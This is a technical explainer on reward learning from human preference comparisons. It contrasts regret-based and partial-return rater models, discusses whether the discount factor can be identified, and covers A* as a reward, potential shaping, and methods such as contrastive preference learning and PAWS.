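The argument requires only that raters choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly over ties. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and it also covers raters who never make a mistake. If error-free raters judge by partial return instead, their answers may not reveal which action is better. Suppose a safe action brings 0, while a risky one is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a win. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9. In both cases, error-free raters who go by partial return rank a winning segment above a safe one and a safe one above a losing one. Those who go by regret prefer both risky segments to the safe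 one when the win is 11, and the safe segment to both risky ones when it is 9.

Under the theorem, the learner recovers a reward function and a discount factor that together have the right optimal policies, but neither has to match the rater's own. In the small task, if the raters have γ = 0.9, their answers fit a reward of 3.6 for "finish" with γ = 0.5 as well as they fit the true reward of 2 with γ = 0.9. In both cases "long" is worth 1.8, "short" has a regret of 0.8, and all other actions have none. For one-step clips, the optimal advantages would also work as rewards, with any discount factor.

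The guarantee applies only if the agent plans with the discount factor that the learner returned with the reward function. If the learner returns a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, and an engineer then plans with a discount factor of 0.3, the agent takes "short".

Longer clips can sometimes determine γ. The earlier test, which adds the step "enter" before the choice between "long" and "short", also works under regret. "Enter" is the only action in its state, so it has no regret, and a mistake in the choice that follows counts γ times as much as it would without the delay. The test still relies on raters who sometimes err.

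The theorem does not cover a learner that fixes γ in advance. Knox and colleagues warn that such a learner may be unable to recover the right optimal policies if its fixed value differs from the rater's.

### The delivery study

All of this assumes that people judge by regret. To test that assumption, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed them a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move had a reward of −1, or −2 on brick. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either event ended the task. The researchers expressed these rewards in dollars and had participants drive the van before comparing any clips.

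The grid was designed so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best move from most cells. This puts the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour.

Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers discarded the answers of 93 of the 143 participants, 58 because they did too poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 because they at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 had given 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

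The next table shows how well each model predicted answers that weren't used to fit it. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual answers.

| Model | Mean loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

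Regret fits people's answers better than partial return, but even the best model leaves most of the variation in individual answers unexplained. The researchers also chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the gap in fit would probably be smaller on clips picked at random.

In the model with free weights, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the end value has a weight of 0.94 and the start value has a weight of −0.53. Pure regret would give 1 and −1, and pure partial return would give 0 and 0. The participants therefore weighted the value of where the van ended up almost as heavily as regret would, but weighted the value of where it started only about half as heavily.

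Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. They scored the policies so that random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model almost always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached that level more often.

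The final dataset included preferences collected solely to help the partial-return model. With only the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. The researchers then collected a second round, with pairs that show whether an extra step is good or bad. The main practical advantage of regret in this study may therefore be that its data doesn't have to be chosen as carefully.

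None of these results measures how people discount. The researchers treated the task as undiscounted and told participants to maximise the van's total earnings, so participants had no reason to care about timing. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999 when computing policies, but only to keep the totals finite for vans that never reach an end. The low weight on the start value is not a sign of discounting either, because in the discounted formula the factor γⁿ shrinks the end value and leaves the start value at full weight. The study therefore supports regret as a description of people's choices, but does not test the theorem's claim about an unknown γ.

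### Raters who misjudge the task

A rater needs a correct picture of the task to judge regret. Marklund and Van Roy object that this is often unrealistic, since people build AI systems partly to get help with decisions they cannot make well themselves.

In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves to the left edge. A learner that assumes regret and knows the true layout can explain this choice only by placing a large reward at the left edge. The agent will then go there and stay away from the treasure.

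Marklund and Van Roy's alternative score is the bootstrapped return:

score = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

Here V is the rater's own estimate of the future, right or wrong, and the learner fits it along with the reward function. In the example, the fitted V contains the mistake about the grid, and the learned reward function still assigns the reward to the treasure.

They prove that this separation works under two assumptions. Some reward function must capture the rater's goals, and the rater must compare clips by imagining how each would continue under some fixed policy and some fixed rules of the environment. The policy and rules may be wrong, but the clip's influence on the imagined future must fade in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a V together reproduce the rater's preferences between clips of every length, that reward function expresses the rater's goals.

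Varying the clip lengths is important because one-step clips in a task without chance reveal only the sum of r and V. If "long" scores 2, its reward could be 0 with a future worth 2, or 2 with a future worth 0. Given the correct rewards for "short" and "finish", an agent that plans with γ = 0.3 takes "short" if the learned reward for "long" is 0, and "long" if it is 2. Fitting V separately protects against false beliefs, but it removes the information about the future that one-step clips provide under regret.

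It also takes a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a 5 × 5 grid who had the same goal but different beliefs about its walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips, about eight times the size of the delivery dataset, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Learning is faster when both clips end in the same state, because V then cancels.

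Assmus and colleagues also doubt that raters know the optimal policy. Their score combines the discounted rewards of the earlier steps with an estimate of the return from the last step onwards. It requires raters only to extrapolate the behaviour they are watching. Assmus and colleagues place this score between partial return and regret.

Clip length then involves a trade-off. If a rater's estimate of the future can be off by ν, the error shifts the score of an n-step clip by at most γⁿ⁻¹ν. At γ = 0.99 this is 96% of ν for a 5-step clip and 61% for a 50-step clip, so the rater's error affects the scores of longer clips less. But if raters can watch only a fixed number of steps, they make fewer comparisons when the clips are longer, and the bound on the sampling error grows with the square root of n. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose as the raters' viewing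 time increased. A program supplied the preferences and took its estimates of the future from the rest of each recorded run, so these tests don't show whether people judge this way.

In the delivery study, participants gave the start state's value a weight of −0.53. This is almost exactly halfway between regret, which subtracts that value in full, and the bootstrapped return and the score used by Assmus and colleagues, which both ignore it. Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions with a score that adds the end value to the partial return and leaves out the start value. This score did not lead to near-optimal driving more often than regret at any sample size. However, they computed the end value by assuming optimal behaviour, so they did not test a separately fitted V. When both clips start in the same state, the start value cancels, so its weight makes no difference.

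### Raters who misjudge the agent

Even a rater who understands the task perfectly may not expect the agent to act optimally. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. They propose that raters score each action by its advantage under the policy they believe the agent will follow, instead of the optimal one. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes learning from comparisons.)

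Such beliefs can distort an estimate of the discount factor, because a rater who distrusts the agent can give the same answers as an impatient one. In the small task, a patient rater with γ = 0.9 might think the agent will give up half the time before it reaches "finish". "Long" is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than "short", and the log-odds in favour of "long" are −0.1. A learner that is given the rewards but models raters as expecting optimal behaviour solves 2γ − 1 = −0.1 and gets γ = 0.45.

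The table compares the scores on a single-step choice between "long" and "short", for correct estimates of the future unless stated otherwise:

| Score | What the rater considers | Share choosing "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | rewards inside the clip | 27% |
| Regret, γ = 0.9 | the best possible continuation | 69% |
| Rewards plus estimated return of the current policy, γ = 0.9 | the continuation under that policy | 69% |
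| Bootstrapped return, no discounting | the rater's own forecast | 73% |
| Advantage under the believed policy, γ = 0.9 | an agent that gives up half the time | 48% |

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by what the agent will be able to do after training. They also bound the loss in expected return when a rater's belief is wrong. Suppose clips last one step, raters make no errors, and the trained policy obeys every preference. If the rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). This bound is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99, so the same misjudgment can reduce return far more when the agent plans far ahead.

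They then simulated agents that sometimes act at random, and raters who assume the right or the wrong amount of randomness. A flawless agent achieved an average return of 7.92 when raters assumed it was flawless, and 3.47 when they assumed half its actions were random. An agent that acted at random half the time achieved −8.45 when raters assumed it was flawless, and −7.36 when they assumed the correct amount of randomness. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10% noise, where the return was 3.11 when raters assumed a flawless agent and 1.47 when their beliefs were correct.

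Such beliefs do affect people's answers. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other, but always legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. After filtering, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers that they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the control group did not differ significantly from either.

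They advise showing raters representative recordings of the agent's current behaviour before asking for preferences. A selection that hides failures would also change the answers, but make them less reliable.

### The cost of computing regret

Computing regret requires V* and Q*, which depend on the whole reward function, so in principle the learner has to solve the planning problem again every time it adjusts its reward estimate.

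Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation. They described the reward as a weighted sum of six features of the delivery task, such as coins and brick cells. For each policy in a prepared collection, they computed the expected discounted total of every feature. A policy's value under any new weights is then the weighted sum of these totals, and the highest value in the collection estimates V*. The policies came from 70 randomly drawn reward functions, and the researchers left out any policy that was optimal for the true reward function.

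These feature totals already contain γ, so the shortcut works for one discount factor at a time. A learner that also searched for γ, as the identifiability theorem assumes, would have to recompute the totals for each value it tried.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that learning with regret is slower and that the loss fluctuated during training, but they argue that the extra computing time is often worthwhile because the method needs fewer human answers. Inverse reinforcement learning also required repeated planning at first, and researchers have since found ways to reduce it. Hejna and co-workers (2023) start from the regret model too, but their method, contrastive preference learning, learns a policy directly from the comparisons, so it doesn't need to compute V* for each new guess at the reward. Dandekar and colleagues used this method in their simulations.

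The regret model is also more sensitive to raters who do not follow it. Knox and colleagues generated answers with one model and learned from them with the other on 100 random grids. Learning with partial return from regret-based answers worked better than the reverse. This does not worry them much, because people do not appear to judge by partial return.

### Training raters to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit a preference model instead of looking for a model that fits people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, aiming to change how people turn their goals into answers without changing the goals.

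When researchers displayed the computed regret or partial return next to each clip, participants' answers closely followed whichever model the researchers had chosen. This is only a proof of concept, because anyone who can compute these numbers already knows the reward function. Teaching participants beforehand to judge by either model also made their answers follow it closely, and this is possible in practice. Rewording the question had a less reliable effect, significant only for particular models in particular settings.

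In a follow-up experiment, the training did not always carry over from one task to another. Participants' answers in the new task did not conform at all to one of the models taught in the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that applying a learned rule in an unfamiliar task may be too tiring.

They also treat regret with and without the correction for luck as separate models, since the two differ whenever outcomes are partly random. In one of their examples, a van enters a tunnel and comes out of another at random, possibly hitting a sheep. Only a rater who judges outcomes rather than decisions will penalise the van for this bad luck.

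Training of this kind could set the discount factor that raters use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat their tasks as undiscounted unless they state otherwise, so people who learn to judge regret in such a task learn to judge with γ = 1, however patient they are themselves. Researchers could in principle teach another value the same way. They would then know the rater's discount factor, but would still have to decide which value is right for the task.

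## Which learned rewards give the same best policy at every discount factor?

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that raters judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues show that when raters actually judge by regret, such an algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage A*, which the agent then mistakenly uses as a reward function. One benefit of this mistake is that if the algorithm learns A* exactly, the planning discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

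### What the algorithm learns

The two preference models differ only in the number g that they add up over a clip. Under partial return g is the reward, and under regret g is A*. The fitting procedure is the same whatever g stands for.

Suppose raters with γ = 0.9 compare single steps of the small task by regret. As before, 31% prefer "short" to "long", 69% prefer "finish" to "short", and they split evenly between "finish" and "long". An algorithm that assumes partial return treats the log-odds as differences in reward, so it places "short" 0.8 below the other two. If it also sets the idle step in the absorbing state to 0 and the data include comparisons with that step, it learns the optimal advantages, which are −0.8 for "short" and 0 for "long" and "finish". These values are poor estimates of the true rewards, which are 1 for "short", 0 for "long" and 2 for "finish", but choosing the action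 with the highest learned value in each state is still optimal.

With longer clips, the algorithm still learns A* if its learning discount factor matches the rater's, because regret discounts later mistakes the same way partial return discounts later rewards. In practice, the algorithm only approximates A* because data are limited, but the exact case is simpler and shows why the method can work.

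### Why the planning discount factor drops out

Knox and colleagues prove a theorem about any reward function whose largest value in every state is 0. For such a function, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only actions with a reward of 0. The proof by Knox and colleagues has four steps:

1. No reward is positive, and discounting only multiplies rewards by weights between 0 and 1. No policy can therefore have a return above 0, so V*(s) ≤ 0 in every state.
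2. Every state offers at least one action with a reward of 0. A policy that always takes such an action has a return of 0, so V*(s) ≥ 0. Together with the first step, this gives V*(s) = 0 in every state.
3. The optimal action value is Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]. Since V* is 0 everywhere, Q*(s, a) = r(s, a).
4. The best actions are those with the highest Q*, so they are also those with the highest immediate reward, which is 0.

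The discount factor appears only in step 3, where it multiplies 0.

A* satisfies the theorem's condition by definition, so an agent that uses A* as its reward function has the same optimal policies as one that uses the original reward function with the rater's discount factor.

The next table applies this to two raters. The agent can plan with any discount factor γ_P from 0 to 1.

| Rater's γ | Learned reward for "short" | Learned reward for "long" | Learned reward for "finish" | Return of "short" | Return of "long" | Choice at every γ_P |
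|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 + γ_P × 0 = 0 | long |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 + γ_P × 0 = −0.5 | short |

Even an agent with γ_P = 0, which considers only the immediate reward, chooses as the rater would. Any reward function that gives the same best policy at every discount factor must give that policy at γ_P = 0, so the best action in each state must bring the highest immediate reward. The plain reward function does not meet this condition for the patient rater, because "short" brings more immediate reward but "long" is better overall.

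A plain reward function can happen to give the same best policy at every discount factor without meeting the theorem's condition. If "finish" had a reward of 0.5 instead of 2, "short" would be best at every discount factor, even though the largest reward in the start state would be 1. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is useful because A* meets it in every task, so it doesn't have to be checked for each one.

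### The rater's discount factor stays in the numbers

The invariance applies only to the discount factor used in planning. The patient rater's −0.8 for "short" comes from 1 − 2 × 0.9, so the rater's discount factor is already part of the learned reward. An engineer who plans with γ_P = 0.25 still gets the patient rater's choice.

With one-step clips, nobody has to know or choose a discount factor, as Knox and colleagues note in slides about the paper. This is convenient if the raters' patience suits the task. If they are too impatient, the engineer can't correct this by planning with a higher discount factor. Raising γ_P from 0.25 to 0.9 would switch the agent from "short" to "long" with a plain reward function, but it has no effect with the impatient rater's A*.

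A* also depends on the task's transitions. If the route is closed after training, so that "long" ends the task immediately with no reward, "short" becomes better under the true reward function, by 1 to 0. Under the patient rater's A*, the agent still takes "long", because the learned rewards are still 0 for "long" and −0.8 for "short". Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed transitions as one reason to learn an actual reward function.

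### Shaping with other potentials

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the agent plans with the same γ. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that no other kind of added reward has even this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

To see what happens at a different discount factor, let γ_S be the value in the shaping formula and γ_P the planning value. Adding up the shaped rewards gives:

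shaped return = plain return − Φ(s₀) + (γ_S − γ_P) × [Φ(s₁) + γ_PΦ(s₂) + γ_P²Φ(s₃) + …]

The last term disappears if the two factors are equal. Otherwise it acts as an extra reward for visiting certain states. If γ_P is less than γ_S, the agent gets a bonus for reaching states with a positive potential and a penalty for reaching states with a negative one.

The table shows the small task with γ_S = 0.9. In the first four rows, the start state has potential 0, and in the last row, the potential is V*, which is 1.8 in the start state and 2 in the middle state.

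| Potential of the middle state | Reward for "short" | Reward for "long" | Reward for "finish" | Agent takes "long" when γ_P is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain reward) | 1 | 0 | 2 | above 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | above 0.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 | 3 | above 0.63 |
| −100 | 1 | −90 | 102 | above 0.892 |
| 2 (V*) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | any value |

With a potential of −100, lowering the planning discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to reverse the choice. If the potential were more negative, an even smaller change would be enough.

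An error in the discount factor matters when the data can't distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions, as is common in inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, warn that very mild errors in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. If potential shaping doesn't change the assumed behaviour, then any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward function is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

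The last row of the table shows why V* is special. Shaping with V* changes the reward to r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which averages to Q*(s, a) − V*(s), or A*, over the possible next states. For example, if the patient rater's A* is used with γ_P = 0.3, "long" has a plain return of only 0.6. The extra term adds (0.9 − 0.3) × 2 = 1.2 for reaching the middle state, which exactly offsets the planner's heavier discounting and brings the total to 1.8. Subtracting the start state's potential of 1.8 leaves 0.

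V* is the only potential that satisfies the theorem's condition when γ_S is below 1. The condition requires the largest value of E[r + γ_SΦ(s′)] − Φ(s) to be 0 in every state, so Φ(s) must equal the largest value of E[r + γ_SΦ(s′)]. This equation defines V* and has only one solution.

Ng and colleagues had already suggested V* as a potential because it makes the remaining learning problem easy. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this is circular, since finding V* requires solving the task it is meant to help solve. Regret-based comparisons offer a way around this because the raters have already judged how good each situation is, and their answers reflect those judgments.

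Other potentials can give misleading immediate rewards even when the optimal policy is safe. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Halfway to the goal, a step toward it earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, but a step into the lava ends the episode and earns 0.5. The discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode have the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so they don't mislead a far-sighted agent. But an agent that planned with γ_P = 0 on the shaping rewards alone would walk into the lava.

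### Acting without planning

If A* is available, the agent can act without planning by taking the action with the highest A* in its current state, which Knox and colleagues call acting greedily on A*. This approach has no planning discount factor, and adding a constant to every value of A* doesn't change which action has the highest value. Treating A* as a reward function and running reinforcement learning leads to the same policy but takes more computation and more trial and error.

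Knox and colleagues measured the disadvantage in 100 randomly generated versions of the delivery grid. For each one, they learned A* from 100,000 error-free preferences simulated from regret. They then ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q* by trial and error, for 1,600 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. The agents learned faster with A* as the reward function than with the true one, whether A* was exact or learned. Acting greedily on the learned A* did better than every version that used reinforcement learning. All of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00003).

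An older result helps explain the faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent with shaped rewards makes the same updates as an agent with unshaped rewards whose initial Q-values equal the potential. With A* as the reward function, the agent therefore learns as if its Q-values started at the optimal value of each state, and it only has to learn which actions are worse than the best one.

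The size of the speed-up probably depends on how the experiment was run. The researchers chose the Q-learning settings by testing them on ten learned A* functions, which may have favoured A*. They also started all Q-values at 0, which is already correct for the best actions when A* is the reward but usually wrong for the true reward. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim about γ, because every run used a planning discount factor of 0.999.

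### An agent that waits forever

The corollary relies on the assumption that a policy is optimal whenever all its actions have zero advantage. This holds for any discount factor below 1, but it can fail if the rater does not discount.

We can add a third action, "wait", to the start state of the small task. It has a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 1, the start state is worth 2 both before and after waiting, so "wait" has an advantage of 2 − 2 = 0, the same as "long". Waiting once does not reduce the total reward, but an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of "wait" never collects any reward.

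Planning on A* doesn't help, because "wait", "long" and "finish" all have a reward of 0, so every sequence of them has a return of 0 whatever γ_P is. The plain reward function's dependence on γ is useful here, because planning with a discount factor of 0.99 would solve the problem. "Long" would be worth 1.98, and waiting one step first would be worth only 1.96.

Choosing at random between tied actions also works, since the agent then eventually takes "long". If the rater discounts even slightly, the actions are not exactly tied. The advantage of "wait" is −(1 − γ)V*, which is −0.18 at γ = 0.9 and about −0.02 at γ = 0.99. With a difference of 0.02, only 50.5% of raters would prefer "long" to "wait", and researchers would need about 80,000 answers to that question to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the 5% significance level.

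This problem did not arise in the learning-speed experiment because every step in its grids had a penalty of 1. It is more likely in tasks that reward only success and have no time penalty.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

Acting greedily requires a learned A* that is accurate in every state. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, instead learn a policy directly from the comparisons. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent is rewarded for being unpredictable as well as for doing the task. In each step it receives:

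r(s, a) − α log π(a|s)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term is a bonus, and it is larger for less likely actions. Its average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of randomness, and α sets its weight. The optimal policy now mixes actions, and its probabilities determine the advantages:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

Here A* and V* include the future bonuses. In the small task with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the optimal policy takes "long" 69% of the time and "short" 31%. The advantages are log 0.69 = −0.37 and log 0.31 = −1.17, which still differ by 0.8.

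The largest advantage in the start state is no longer 0, so the earlier theorem doesn't apply. But a similar argument does. Take any policy π̂ and use α log π̂(a|s) as the reward. An agent that follows a policy π then receives, on average in state s:

E[α log π̂(a|s) − α log π(a|s)] = −α × KL(π, π̂)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in that state and positive otherwise. So the agent can't receive more than 0 on average in any step, and it receives 0 in every step if it follows π̂. The entropy-regularised value of every state is therefore 0, and π̂ is the optimal policy. This is true at every planning discount factor, because γ only changes the weights of terms that are all 0. Hejna and colleagues use this argument to show that a reward function and its A* have the same optimal policy in this setting too, which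 extends the result of Knox and colleagues.

However, the agent has to keep the entropy bonus. Suppose the middle state offers ten equivalent ways to finish, each with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the optimal policy takes "long" 88% of the time and then picks each way of finishing 10% of the time. The log-probabilities are −0.13 for "long", −2.10 for "short" and −2.30 for each way of finishing. An agent that uses these as rewards and keeps the bonus takes "long" 88% of the time at any γ_P. Without the bonus, "long" is worth −0.13 − 2.30γ_P, while "short" is worth −2.10. The agent therefore takes "long" at γ_P = 0.5, where "long" is worth −1.28, but "short" at γ_P = 0.9, where "long" is worth −2.20.

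Language-model training and many other applications replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ. The reward is then α log(π̂/μ) and the penalty is α log(π/μ), so μ cancels and the optimal value is again 0 at every discount factor. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this version.

Contrastive preference learning never has to plan with these rewards. It puts the log-probabilities straight into the regret model and scores a segment as follows:

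score = α[log π(a₀|s₀) + γ log π(a₁|s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ log π(aₙ₋₁|sₙ₋₁)]

The learner adjusts the policy until these scores fit the answers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the learner can't add a constant to all of them, as it could with rewards.

The score still depends on the discount factor, and Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes the rater's γ is known. A wrong value distorts what the policy learns from decisions late in a clip. For the patient rater, the choice between "long" and "short" has log-odds of 0.8 at the beginning of a clip but only 0.8 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.1, after 20 steps. If the choice appeared only at that later position in the training data, a policy trained with γ = 1 would take "long" 52% of the time instead of 69%. Hejna and colleagues suggest that future methods could learn γ as well.

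P-IQL learns a reward function by assuming that raters judge clips by partial return, then runs reinforcement learning with that reward. In tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the simulated raters judged by regret, so P-IQL was in effect using an approximation of A* as its reward. Contrastive preference learning did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison. With camera images as input, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

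Results with real human preferences were mixed. Contrastive preference learning scored higher than P-IQL on a dataset from a simulated hopping robot (109 to 89) but lower on one from a simulated walking robot (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences for the walking robot didn't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

### Using whole segments

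All of these methods need the right number for each step, but a comparison gives only the difference between two sums. Suppose the patient raters compare only the two complete routes, "long" then "finish" against "short" then an idle step, and the log-odds of preferring the first are 0.8. The true advantages fit this result, but if the learner adds up rewards without discounting, so does a reward of −0.4 for "long", 1.2 for "finish" and 0 for the other steps. An agent that plans with these rewards takes "long" only if γ_P is above 1/3, so its best policy again depends on the planning discount factor.

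*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) learns an advantage function from comparisons but uses only its total over each segment, so the policy doesn't depend on how the learner divides that total among the steps. The policy learns to imitate the recorded segments, each weighted by e^(total advantage/λ), where a smaller λ gives the best segments a larger share of the weight. With λ = 1, the route through "long" gets e^0.8, or about 2.2, times the weight of the other. If both routes are equally common in the data, the policy takes "long" 69% of the time.

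The method has no planning step, so it has no planning discount factor. It also leaves γ out of the segment total, which assumes that raters weigh a mistake equally wherever it occurs in a clip. This is weaker than assuming that raters have γ = 1, because the advantages themselves can still discount future rewards at any rate.

Taranovic and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, using preferences simulated from the action probabilities of a well-trained policy. The table gives average success rates, with PAWS and its single-step variant each using the simpler of two neural networks.

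| Method | How it uses the data | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | imitates all segments equally | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive preference learning | fits the policy's log-probabilities | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | uses a learned advantage as the reward | 49% | 71% |
| PAWS with single-step weights | weights each action by its own advantage | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS | weights whole segments | 51% | 78% |

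The two PAWS rows differ only in how they use the learned advantages, so the gap of 11 percentage points suggests that the values for individual steps are much less reliable than the totals. The effect of clip length supports this explanation. The two variants are identical with one-step clips, but the success rate of the single-step variant falls sharply as the clips get longer, and most of the drop occurs by a length of about 16.

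P-IQL did slightly better than contrastive preference learning here, unlike in most of the earlier tests, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either using A* as a reward or avoiding reinforcement learning. Taranovic and colleagues also used different recorded behaviour, collected from four policies that ranged from poor to good, so the actions within a segment tended to be of similar quality. They expect single-step weights to work better when good and bad actions are mixed within a segment, because PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight.

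## How does estimation error bring the dependence back?

The planning discount factor has no effect if the best action in every state has a learned reward of exactly 0, but comparisons don't guarantee this. Researchers usually compare segments of equal length. Adding the same number c to the reward of every step raises the undiscounted score of each n-step segment by nc, so the difference between the two scores, the choice probabilities and the loss stay the same. This is also true with discounting inside the segments, because both scores then rise by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

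In the small task, for raters who judge by regret with γ = 0.9, the advantages are −0.8 for "short" and 0 for "long" and "finish". Learned values of −1.8, −1 and −1 fit the raters' answers equally well, as do 99.2, 100 and 100. More answers of the same kind can't distinguish these sets of values, so Knox and colleagues call the largest learned value arbitrary.

A constant in the reward remains free because the compared segments have equal lengths. Skalse and colleagues prove that no constant remains free if raters compare segments of every length, including empty ones. For example, when raters compare a two-step segment with a one-step segment, the constant enters one score twice and the other once, so it does not cancel.

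### One constant or several

With one-step segments, the number of free constants depends on which steps the researchers pair. If they pair steps from different states, such as "finish" with "short", the comparisons link all the steps. Fixing the value of one step then fixes the others, so only one constant remains free for the whole task.

If both steps in a pair always start in the same state, the answers depend only on reward differences between actions in that state, so the learner can add a different constant to the rewards in each state and fit the answers equally well. The small task has only one such pair, "short" against "long". "Finish" is the only action in the middle state, so it never appears in a comparison and its learned reward could be anything. Language-model training usually has this form, with prompts as states. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues,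 2023) treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

### A shift that reverses the choice

Suppose the learned values in the small task are all 1 too low, so that "short" has a reward of −1.8 and "long" and "finish" each have −1. The absorbing state still gives 0.

| Planning discount factor γ_P | Return of "short" | Return of "long" | Choice |
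|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | −1 | long |
| 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.5 | long |
| 0.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | either |
| 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.9 | short |
| 1 | −1.8 | −2 | short |

The agent chooses "short" whenever γ_P exceeds 0.8, so it chooses wrongly even if the engineer plans with the raters' own discount factor of 0.9. The shift applies twice on the route through "long", which has two steps, but only once on "short".

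For a general shift c, the agent takes "long" when γ_P × c is above −0.8. A shift of −0.5 doesn't change the choice at any discount factor, but a shift of −2 reverses it when γ_P is above 0.4. Positive shifts favour the longer route, which these raters want anyway, but they can mislead an agent trained on the answers of impatient raters with γ = 0.25. For those raters, the advantages are 0 for "short", −0.5 for "long" and 0 for "finish". With a shift of 1, "short" is worth 1 and "long" is worth 0.5 + γ_P, so the agent takes "long" when γ_P is above 0.5.

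If each state has its own constant, the start state's constant cancels because both options begin there, but the middle state's constant is enough to cause the error. With the correct values for "short" and "long" and a reward of −1 for "finish", the patient raters' agent again switches to "short" when γ_P is above 0.8.

### Why it matters when episodes end

In an episode of T steps, a constant shift adds this amount to the return:

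c(1 + γ_P + γ_P² + … + γ_Pᵀ⁻¹)

If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same is true of tasks that never end, where the amount is c/(1 − γ_P) for γ_P below 1. But if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, a positive shift rewards it for continuing and a negative shift rewards it for stopping early.

The planning discount factor determines how strong this incentive is. At γ_P = 0, the shift adds c to the return of every episode, regardless of its length. With c = 1, a 100-step episode gains 3.5 more than a 10-step episode at γ_P = 0.9, 54 more at 0.99 and 90 more at 1.

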